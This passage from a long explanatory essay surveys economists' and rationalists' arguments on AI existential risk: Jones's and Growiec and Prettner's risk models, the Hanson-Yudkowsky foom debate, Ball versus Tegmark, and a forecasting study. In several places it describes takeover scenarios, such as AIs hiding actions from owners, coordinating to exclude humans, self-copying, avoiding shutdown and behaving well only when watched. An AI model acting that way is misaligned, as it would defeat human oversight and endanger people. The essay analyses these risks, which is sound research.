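| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption would raise well-being from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%, if the alternative were to stay at 6 forever. But once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would bring about half of that gain anyway, so the cutoff is half as high, at 7.1%.

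Longer lives have a much bigger effect because, unlike extra money, extra years don't lose their value as they accumulate. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly risk of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In his model, this makes the future worth a third more, even if nobody gets richer. A 25% chance of extinction would exactly cancel that gain, and higher consumption slightly raises the maximum risk worth accepting.

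So the optimists' best argument is about medicine, and economic growth itself adds little unless γ is close to 1. But Jones assumes that people care about extinction only because individuals would die, so he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could lower the cutoffs.

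Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower Jones's cutoff for acceptable risk. It lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% with infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no medical gains, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. But it raises the cutoff from 30% to 91% when lives are twice as long, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones's social planner is explicitly a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being, so longer lives also count for more when they produce a larger population.

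The 91% depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. Medicine would keep improving without AI, and society could also adopt AI later. Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until people can't reduce the risk any further, but he leaves this out of the model. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a 2024 commentary on his paper, adds the option of a pause. Its original table of pauses contained a coding error, and according to an August 2025 update, the corrected results show that pausing is better in some cases.

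Jones's assumptions are enough to calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. Among the cases with γ = 2, the one most favorable to AI has infinite consumption and lives twice as long. If the risk today is 10%, far below the 30% cutoff for that case, adopting AI now is much better than giving it up. Waiting a year is better still if it lowers the risk to below about 9.5%, and waiting ten years is better than adopting now if it lowers the risk to below about 4.5%. Each year of delay therefore has to remove roughly half a percentage point of risk. Without the medical gains, and starting from a risk of 5%, a one-year delay has to remove only about 0.2 points.

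These thresholds are low enough that a productive year of safety research might meet them, and high enough that an idle pause would not.

### How much to spend on safety

A society that is going to build AI anyway can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the COVID pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of one person's death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person.

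The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk depends on the size of the risk, the value of life and how effective the spending is. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount could remove more than half. He finds that society should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, even if it cares only about people alive today. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, although the best amount is zero in a third of them. If one future generation also counts, the figure in the main case rises to 29.5%.

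These figures look too high by Jones's own reckoning. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He values the life people would have left after the decade at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption. The March 2025 draft seems to measure income by the decade but the value of life in years, which makes life count for ten times too much. With the same units throughout, his formula gives these results:

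| Risk over the decade | Who counts | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | People alive today | Nothing |
| 1% | One future generation as well | About 2.7% of output |
| 5% | People alive today | 8.3% of output |
| 10% | People alive today | 15.8% of output |

The abstract of the published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most cases, even without counting future generations. That conclusion holds if one accepts AI researchers' median estimate of the risk, 5% to 10%, but not if one puts it at 1%.

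Some safety spending could be worthwhile even at a 1% risk. The table shows zero because Jones assumes that even the first dollar buys very little safety, but some projects are probably much better than others. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a program that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks. They think this is a better basis for policy in a democracy than an appeal to the distant future, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

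### A much stricter answer

The strictest cutoffs come from Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the paper that Pethokoukis discussed. They divide the route to catastrophe into four questions. The first two are whether AI that outperforms people at all valuable work will arrive, and whether it will take over the important decisions. The others are whether its goals will conflict with human welfare from the start, and, if not, whether people will be unable to correct goals that turn out badly later. If the probabilities are p₁ to p₄, then

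p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With 50% for each, p(doom) is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner also describe five ways in which a takeover could end in disaster:

- The AI pursues a goal that has nothing to do with people and uses up the energy they need.
- Its measure of human welfare leaves out something vital, such as breathable air.
- Its measure of welfare includes something lethal, such as an addictive drug.
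- Rapid growth has side effects that build up until they kill people.
- The AI stops working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

They then ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and AI raises growth to 30%. The planner should go ahead only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The cutoff is about 45% if γ is 1 and about 0.0005% if γ is 2.

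Jones's cutoffs for γ = 2 are thousands of times higher than that, mainly because the two papers use different assumptions about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at a bare minimum of consumption. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum, roughly as if a person could get by on a dollar a year. On that assumption, life today is so close to the best possible life that there is almost nothing to gain from taking the risk. If the minimum were a fiftieth of today's consumption, their main cutoff would rise from 0.28% to about 9%.

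Jones chooses his formula to match what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death, which is a better method. But his formula also implies, oddly, that with γ = 2, anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead. Hundreds of millions of people live on less than that and clearly consider their lives worth living. Neither formula deserves much trust at incomes far from those its author had in mind, including the incomes in the richest futures.

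Growiec and Prettner also assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If people could keep control and still get most of the growth, the planner would choose that over the gamble.

They also estimate that even a planner with γ at 1 would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in that scenario grows by 30% a year, so people would get back to where they started in seven or eight years. The estimate therefore implies that removing the risk would justify a delay of at least that length.

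### How Pethokoukis read it

In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis (2025) concluded from Growiec and Prettner's paper that some people who speak calmly of pauses and guardrails actually want to end AI development. He read an early version, in which the acceptable risk was below one in a hundred thousand if people are as cautious as research suggests. He is right that a planner with those preferences would probably not build the most advanced AI. But Growiec and Prettner recommend investing much more in safety research, and Pethokoukis acknowledges that they know nobody is about to stop developing AI.

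His objections are more convincing than his headline. He writes that the conclusions depend on assumptions about risk and future value that nobody can prove, and that changing them slightly changes the advice. The jump from 0.28% to 45% when γ falls from 1.5 to 1 supports his argument.

He also thinks the paper neglects existing dangers that AI might reduce. In an April 2026 revision, Growiec and Prettner respond by accepting that AI could design vaccines or help with disarmament, which would favor building it, but they note that it could also help someone design a pathogen. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100, with about ten percentage points due to AI. That leaves less than seven points for everything else. On those figures, an AI that eliminated every other danger would still not make up for the risk it brought. Someone who thinks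 nuclear war is much more dangerous than AI would reach the opposite conclusion.

Pethokoukis raises another objection, which he calls deeper and takes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen argues that AI is only mathematics and code, so it has no wants and no more reason to kill us than a toaster has. But Growiec and Prettner's argument doesn't assume that AI has feelings or is hostile. It assumes only that a system effectively pursues an objective that conflicts with what people need, and mathematics and code could do that without being alive.

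Despite his criticism, he wants to proceed carefully and adapt, and he thinks a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be warranted. A reader of Jones could reach much the same policy.

### Guesses on both sides

Optimists can fairly reply that the risk figures in these models are guesses. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up." In his simplest model, if γ is 1, society should use AI for forty years when the yearly risk is 1%, but not at all when it is 2%.

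The benefits are guesses too. No country as rich as the United States has grown at 10% a year for decades, let alone 30%, and nobody knows whether AI can double the human lifespan. Jones chose 10% to be generous about AI's benefits. Cutoffs are useful because they don't require an estimate of the risk. They show how high the risk would have to be before a given set of benefits no longer justified it, and readers can compare that with their own estimates.

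Economists who expect bottlenecks to slow AI's effects should assume smaller benefits. If AI raises growth only from 2% to 2.5%, as Cowen predicts, and γ is 2, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 0.9%. If AI also adds ten years to the hundred-year life expectancy he assumes, the cutoff rises to about 5.5%, so even a modest medical gain outweighs the economic one. Society should accept a risk only for benefits it can't get more safely, and some of the medical gain might come from specialized drug-design systems, which carry less risk of a takeover.

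Slower progress would probably reduce the danger as well. Jones observes that AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the circumstances where it would also make people enormously richer. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, still doubts the economics behind forecasts of rapid superintelligence. He may be right, but then he can't expect most of the growth that would justify taking a large risk. An optimist can consistently expect small benefits with a tiny risk, or huge benefits with a serious risk, but it is much harder to defend expecting huge benefits with a tiny risk.

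## What have economists' debates with rationalist writers settled?

Economists and rationalist writers were arguing about AI long before ChatGPT. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, who both wrote for Overcoming Bias at the time, debated whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom." Such a takeoff would leave people no time to adapt in the way economists expect. Their posts fill much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of more than 700 pages that also includes a 2011 live debate.

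### Two accounts of self-improvement

Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing a plan from a company called UberTool. The company plans to build tools that help it build better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only once it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that good tools require, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

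He also argued that a leader rarely stays far ahead, because competitors copy one another, follow shared standards and buy each other's parts. He did expect machine intelligence to make the economy grow extremely fast, but he thought many firms would share in the growth.

Yudkowsky replied that people have improved their tools for thousands of years using the same brains, but an AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements. He also pointed out that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet people are vastly more powerful, so he saw no sign of diminishing returns up to the human level. Neurons also run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors.

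To illustrate one of Yudkowsky's arguments, suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If programs running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. The whole endless series, including the first 18 months, takes three years. Yudkowsky didn't expect growth to continue to infinity, but he thought a loop like this could make an AI far more capable.

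Hanson objected that the calculation leaves out diminishing returns. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and every doubling takes 18 months. If each takes one and a half times as much research, the doublings still accelerate, but the whole series takes six years. The speed of the takeoff depends heavily on how quickly research gets harder, and neither man had a good estimate of that rate.

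They also disagreed about how much growth a takeover would require. Hanson put it at more than twenty orders of magnitude, and noted that twenty brilliant insights, each doubling an AI's abilities, would multiply them only a millionfold. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might develop for years before reaching a critical point, and would then need two to six orders of magnitude of growth to invent molecular nanotechnology. He added that his argument would still hold for a two-year takeoff. Hanson replied that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.

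Yudkowsky also worried about a takeoff in which many AIs advance together, because they could agree to cut slow and defenseless humans out of their legal system. Hanson thought this would be hard to do safely, since AIs would need the same legal institutions to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought AIs that could inspect each other's source code would coordinate much more easily than people. This disagreement has outlasted much of the rest of the debate because it doesn't depend on a single AI getting far ahead.

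### What later AI bore out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a post on LessWrong, checks the predictions in the book against later events. Some are about Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, and whole-brain emulations ("ems"), which are scanned human brains running as software.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Language models far surpassed it |
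| Will AI or ems come first? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Developers routinely transfer it |
| Will advances in one project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Does progress depend on huge computing power? | No | Largely | Yes |

Hanson's views have held up slightly better than Yudkowsky's. In 2008 Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. But deep learning began advancing quickly in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than before, and the computing power used in the biggest projects then doubled about every six months until 2020. Most leading systems also came to use one design, the transformer, so an improvement in one could help many others.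 Hanson had expected this kind of convergence, based on economic theory.

Other predictions are harder to score. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters little. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools. GPT-4, a far more general system, learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky has also said he argued in the debate for something like simple designs that generalize widely, but the post reports that a search of the book found no clear statement of this.

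Hanson's successes make it less likely that a small team could take over the world from a basement, but they provide little evidence about whether AI will do what its makers want. A company could spend billions on computing power, use the same methods as its rivals, and still build something it can't control. The absence of a takeoff so far doesn't settle the matter either, because Yudkowsky expected one only after AI became good enough at improving itself.

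Yudkowsky's success on ems, or copies of human brains, matters because it weakens one of Hanson's reasons for optimism. Hanson expected ems to do much of the work in a machine economy, and they would have human values. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander writes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, which probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Hanson could answer that language models resemble people in some ways because they learn from human writing, but imitating how people write is weaker evidence of human values than copying a brain.

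### Hanson's position on risk

Hanson is an unusual optimist because he expects enormous change. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) predicts that within the next few centuries the world economy will go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months. He extrapolates from three earlier jumps in growth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. In each case, he says, a large part of the existing world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. He thinks a decade would give companies plenty of time to find alignment problems through ordinary testing.

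Three cases are weak evidence for how long a fourth will take. They are better evidence that growth can accelerate sharply than that the next acceleration will be slow enough to be safe.

The passage on foom in his Quillette essay, which a forum post on the essay reproduces, gives the scenario a probability of "much less than one percent." He argues that it requires too many unlikely things to happen together:

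- An AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
- The method works on a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working as the AI becomes many orders of magnitude more capable.
- The project keeps the method from its competitors.
- The AI becomes an agent that pursues goals of its own.
- Those goals change radically as it grows.
- Its owners, who test and monitor it because it is so profitable, don't notice.

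If each of these six assumptions had a 40% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 0.4%. But some may be unnecessary. A commenter on the forum post noted that the AI's goals don't have to change if they were wrong from the start. The secrecy assumption is also unnecessary if many companies build AIs with the same hidden fault. Without those two assumptions, the chance rises to 2.6%. The remaining four are probably related, since an AI skilled enough to transform its own design might also be good at hiding its actions. Hanson's argument works well against the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008, but not nearly as well against a gradual loss of control to many AIs.

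Hanson explains much of the fear of AI as fear of the future in general. In his 2023 post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human cultures change about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects those to change more than fifty times as fast within a century or so, which would soon give our descendants values very different from ours even without AI. He asks why it should matter so much whether they come from "metal and math" or from sex and parenting. He also thinks people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming, and says the public did roughly that with nuclear power. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his 2022 comparison of fear of AI with old fears about immigration and about giving young people too much freedom.

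This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep the future exactly like the present, but it doesn't show that an AI successor would be at least as good as a human one. Our grandchildren will need breathable air and food, however strange their beliefs become. An AI might not need either, so it would have less reason to preserve the conditions that keep people alive.

Hanson also accepts some outcomes that safety advocates would call disasters. He grants that AIs might gradually become richer than humans, and that people could live comfortably but no longer run civilization. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that Yudkowsky would consider even Hanson's optimistic future doom. So although Hanson puts the probability of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%, according to the post, they are partly estimating different things. Evidence about how fast AI improves can't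 settle whether humans should stay in charge.

Hanson takes more seriously the danger of a sudden shift to an economy that AI dominates. Owners of AIs, or of the hardware, energy and land that AIs need, would do well, while nearly everyone else would lose their wages and could starve without enough charity. He suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. He is less worried that AIs will exploit their position as managers to enrich themselves, because he finds no support in economic research for the idea that this problem grows as managers become smarter than owners. But that research is about human managers, whose intelligence varies within a narrow range.

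Hanson has long argued for waiting to work on the rest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people will understand the problem better later and that resources spent on it now could be used for other things. In 2023 he compared working on AI control today to someone in the year 1500 trying to figure out how to control the weapons and organizations of the twentieth century.

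Liron Shapira, who later hosted the podcast Doom Debates, answered in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) that the comparison leaves out what makes AI urgent. Nobody in 1500 was a decade or two away from building something far smarter than people that might kill everyone if they couldn't control it. He also questioned Hanson's extrapolation from growth trends and could find no rule for when that method applies. In his example, one would study the explosion and its effects to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, and it would be irrelevant that past economic transitions took longer than a few minutes.

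Hanson gave his best answer to the rationalists in the comments, where he accused Shapira of using the AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners fail to stop it early, even though it becomes superintelligent only after they have failed. He also noted that Shapira had no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve. Another commenter replied that owners could miss the danger without being outwitted, because nobody had a good measure of which capabilities were dangerous and most companies had no system for halting training automatically. Ordinary software supports this reply. For example, the Heartbleed bug, a flaw in encryption code used by much of the internet, went unnoticed for about two years.

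Shapira is right that Hanson's trends can't put a limit on how fast a new process will go, but Hanson is right that the takeoff story needs an account of its early stages, when the AI is still weak enough to stop. Each has reason to support better tests of AI systems, which would help address both points.

### Ball against Tegmark

Ball and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had a similar argument in late 2025. In October the institute had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Neither man is an economist, but Ball used several arguments that economists favor. Shapira hosted the debate and published a transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

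Tegmark and Ball disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. Tegmark wants companies to convince independent experts that a powerful system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must. He complained that the United States regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. Ball thinks that anyone proposing a new system of prior approval must show that its benefits justify its costs, which he considers enormous. He added that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific statements about parts such as turbine blades, not for proof that a plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write an equivalent list of statements for a system as general as a frontier model.

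Ball also argued that a ban would have to define superintelligence, and any definition would cover useful systems. He expects that by about 2030 an AI will have largely solved mathematics and will be better than anyone at legal reasoning and coding, without being dangerous in the way Tegmark fears. Tegmark answered that his "FDA for AI" wouldn't need a definition. The law would name harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and companies would have to show that the risk is low enough. He said nuclear regulators similarly require a calculation showing that a reactor will melt down less than once in 10,000 years.

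His main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The actual history differs but helps his case. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies, nearly all outside the United States, because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it there.

Ball's strongest reply was about how a regulator behaves once it exists. He said the FDA tests drugs for their average effect on large groups, which suits an older picture of disease and holds back treatments tailored to one patient. He also expected an AI regulator to extend its work to job losses and other concerns. He wouldn't support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but the results wouldn't concern him. A panel of unions and other interest groups, though, might block a good model because it threatened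 jobs. This is a reason to write a narrow law, but Ball argues that democratic politics rarely keeps such laws narrow.

Ball made his clearest concession on tail risk, meaning a small chance of an enormous loss. He wanted courts to handle most harms through lawsuits after the fact, and Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball agreed that liability wouldn't help in that case, or in a pandemic that caused $100 trillion of damage, which no company could pay. He accepted that such risks can justify other kinds of policy, but preferred controls on the physical steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Those controls could stop some misuse but would do little against an AI that its makers had lost control of. Ball said he hadn't seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would happen.

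Ball expected general safety standards to develop from experience over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might come only after superintelligence, Ball said, "Maybe. Yes." Tegmark thinks it would be fatal for the standards to come that late. He argued that learning from accidents worked for cars, but that nobody would sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and wait to see what happened.

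Ball and Tegmark also discussed the 2008 argument about recursive self-improvement. Ball said people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and the process has never accelerated out of control. Tegmark replied that people have been part of every such loop, and that their slowness has limited its speed.

When Shapira asked for probabilities, Ball put the chance that AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could legally launch superintelligence without anything like an FDA. Shapira summed this up as 0.1% against 90%, which overstated Ball's figure tenfold. The two estimates are also for different events, since humans could lose control without mass deaths, and Tegmark's assumes a lack of regulation that he thinks is avoidable. Ball fears that a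 licensing system would help bring about tyranny, which he considers much more likely than extinction.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

People may be slower to change their minds in public debates than in private because they have an audience to impress. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Over eight weeks in 2023, it had 22 people who disagreed about AI exchange arguments and look for the sources of their disagreement. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all specialists in the subject. The study counted both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers as existential catastrophes.

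| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The first two rows show almost no persuasion. The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, and many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments they had heard. With only 22 people, the exact figures don't matter much, but a lack of time or attention doesn't easily explain a difference of more than a hundredfold after eight weeks.

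The last row is more surprising because the groups gave fairly similar estimates for its question, which covers extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. Many skeptics evidently thought AI could go very badly, but not so soon or so completely. Someone who sees a 30% chance of severe harm within a thousand years is not relaxed about AI, although a distant danger leaves more time to prepare.

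The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent testing group such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

A later study by the institute used a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI specialists had made short-term predictions and estimated extinction risk. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the more skeptical superforecasters by more. But the researchers found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term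 questions and how worried they were about the long term. Skeptics who underestimated the speed of progress have reason to rethink their timelines, but they can't infer from that error how dangerous the resulting systems will be.

### Why few people change sides

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose everyone agrees that a test result is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A person who started at 20% should move to about 71%, and one who started at 0.1% to only about 1%. Both have responded correctly, and the gap between them has grown from about 20 points to 70. A skeptic who barely moves in a debate may therefore not be stubborn, but still has to defend starting at 0.1%.

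People choose their starting points largely by deciding which past cases count. The institute's skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky had split in the same way, with Hanson comparing AI to farming and industry and Yudkowsky wanting to also include the origins of life and human intelligence. When Hanson rejected models that experience hadn't tested, Yudkowsky complained that this left him with little to talk about, since his whole argument was about minds unlike any that exist. Alexander's reply to Cowen ran into the same problem when it offered competing counts of inventions and species.

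The burden of proof makes this worse, because each side can treat a lack of evidence as a point in its favor. Ball opposes a licensing system because he has seen no convincing mechanism for extinction, while Tegmark wants licensing because he has seen no convincing method of control. Both can be right about what is missing, and neither has to change his policy until someone produces that evidence.

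The debaters also disagree about timing. Hanson would rather wait until AI systems are concrete enough to study, while Yudkowsky and Tegmark think that may be too late. Debates about extinction produce few results that could prove anyone wrong, although Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky has a set end date.

### Concessions and common ground

The debates have produced better questions. In 2008 the dispute was about whether an AI could "foom," or rapidly improve itself to far beyond human ability. It now includes how quickly research gets harder, how fast advances spread between companies, and whether tests can catch a model that behaves well only while people are watching. Researchers can investigate all of these questions without first agreeing on p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

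Both sides have also conceded some points. By 2011 Hanson had accepted that Cyc might hold too little information or store it in the wrong format, and Yudkowsky had accepted that chess programs benefited from shared techniques. Tegmark told Ball that lawsuits and learning from mistakes are good enough for most AI tools, including self-driving cars and protein-folding systems. He wants prior approval only for the most dangerous kinds. Similar debates have continued with people from other fields, and in 2026 Alexander exchanged letters with the psychologist Steven Pinker.

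The two sides have agreed more easily on policy than on risk. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case before launch that its model won't overthrow the US government. Ball didn't endorse this, but he said he would be open, depending on the details, to asking AI companies for guarantees based on tests of their models. He also thinks companies would hold back a model that seemed able to overthrow the government, so he should expect the requirement to be a small burden on them. He still objects that regulators would expand it.

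Even Ball's 0.01% risk would justify a lot of spending on safety. If the risk is that everyone dies, eliminating it would be worth about $340 billion to the United States alone, at the value per life that federal agencies use.

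## Why do the optimists distrust government control of AI?

Ball's fear that regulators would expand even a narrow safety law comes from public choice, the branch of economics that treats officials and politicians as people who respond to their own incentives. The optimists have three other main reasons for distrust. They doubt that officials have the skill and speed to judge AI models, they expect early rules to be hard to undo, and they think American restraint would let China take the lead.

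Many of the optimists were wary of government long before AI. Ball calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), and thinks AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new forms of civilization possible.

Thierer advocates "permissionless innovation," the title of his 2014 book. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that government should step in only when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He thinks lawmakers who plan around the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones. His favorite precedent is the internet, which the Clinton administration chose to regulate lightly in the 1990s and which American companies came to dominate. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* discusses him under the option of letting the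 market handle AI.

The internet is a good precedent for technologies whose failures people can survive and fix. But Thierer's principle makes an exception for serious harm, so it can't settle the argument about extinction. People who accept the principle can still disagree about how compelling the case for harm has to be, as Ball and Tegmark did.

### How an agency grows

Suppose Congress creates an agency of 200 people to check whether frontier models could help someone build a biological weapon. Only a few such models come out each year, and most pass. The agency's budget depends on its workload, so its director has a reason to look for more work. Its officials will also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but not for delaying a useful model by a year.

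Other groups then notice that the agency can block AI products. Suppose a rule that keeps AI tutors out of schools is worth $1,000 a year to each of three million teachers, or $3 billion in total, but costs each of 340 million Americans $20, or $6.8 billion. The teachers have a union and a strong reason to lobby, while hardly anyone will write to Congress over $20, so the rule may pass even though it does more harm than good.

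The companies that the agency supervises can also capture it, because it needs their information and hires their former employees. If complying costs $20 million a year, a company the size of OpenAI can easily pay, but a small competitor may have to close. Large companies may therefore support regulation for reasons unrelated to safety.

Ball raised the problem of interest groups when arguing against Tegmark, and gave examples in his 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours. He expects teachers' unions, actors and therapists to fight AI through any central regulator of frontier models, such as the one in the original version of California's SB 1047. He pointed to laws in Nevada and Illinois that bar chatbots from providing mental health services, and to workplace rules that require a person to carry out inspections a drone could do. He accepts that society may want to protect some jobs, but wants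 it to decide that openly, not through a board meant to prevent catastrophes.

His examples weaken part of his argument. Therapists won protection in Nevada and Illinois although neither state had a frontier AI regulator. Interest groups can lobby the legislature directly, so not having an agency doesn't stop them. Some agencies also stay narrow. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated accidents for more than half a century without gaining the power to write safety rules. Lobbyists would have much less to gain from influencing an AI agency that could test models and publish the results, but not block them.

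In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) uses the capture argument to argue for government oversight rather than against it. He argues that a government without its own experts or procedures is already captured, because it has to act on whatever companies tell it. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency and protect it from both industry and politicians.

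### What officials can judge

State capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, is a separate problem. Even well-meaning officials may not understand what they are regulating. In a March 2026 column that he excerpted on Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen wrote that Congress "simply isn't up to the job." He argued that an AI law passed in 2024 would already be badly out of date, because few outsiders then worried about autonomous agents, which had since become the main concern.

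Cowen preferred what he called "off the books" regulation. The big AI companies kept national security officials informed about their progress and knew that an alarming product would lead to formal restrictions, so they had a reason to build fairly safe products even without a law requiring it. Cowen thought this had worked relatively well, but he wrote that it couldn't last because someone would eventually demand a formal answer about what was allowed.

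He also opposes nationalizing AI because he doubts the government could build it well. In another March column, as summarized in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that the government built the atomic bomb through top-down control, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China. Governments also have a poor record with advanced software. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and a federal lab could hardly compete for them because most US civil servants earn less than about $200,000. But testing a model takes far fewer people than building one, so this is a better argument against a state-run AI project than against a state-run testing office.

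Ball saw the problem from inside the White House. When Wiblin asked him whether the military might hand its decisions over to AI, he answered that the real difficulty was getting the military to use AI at all. Some of its nuclear submarines won't retire until the 2050s. He also expects AI to change government, perhaps shrinking it toward the size of the early federal government, which he says had about 1,000 employees. He therefore sees little sense in extending today's aging institutions to cover AI.

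Governments have particular trouble predicting fast growth. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, a rate that multiplies its size more than ninefold in a decade. An agency that made the same mistake about AI would write rules for models that were no longer in use.

But Winter and Bullock don't conclude that government should stay out, and some optimists don't either. In a 2020 post, Cowen proposed "state capacity libertarianism," the view that markets need a strong state, which need not be a large one. He blamed many American failures on governments that can't do their jobs. This view suggests that if the Commerce Department lacks people who can tell whether a model is dangerous, it should hire them.

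Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, goes further in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-part essay from his newsletter. He was an anarchist as a teenager but came to think that individual liberty depends on capable states. He borrows from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea of a "narrow corridor" between a state so strong that it becomes despotic and a society so strong that nobody can enforce the law. He writes that Switzerland is highly decentralized and free because its institutions work, whereas Afghanistan's weak state allowed the Taliban to step in and supply order.

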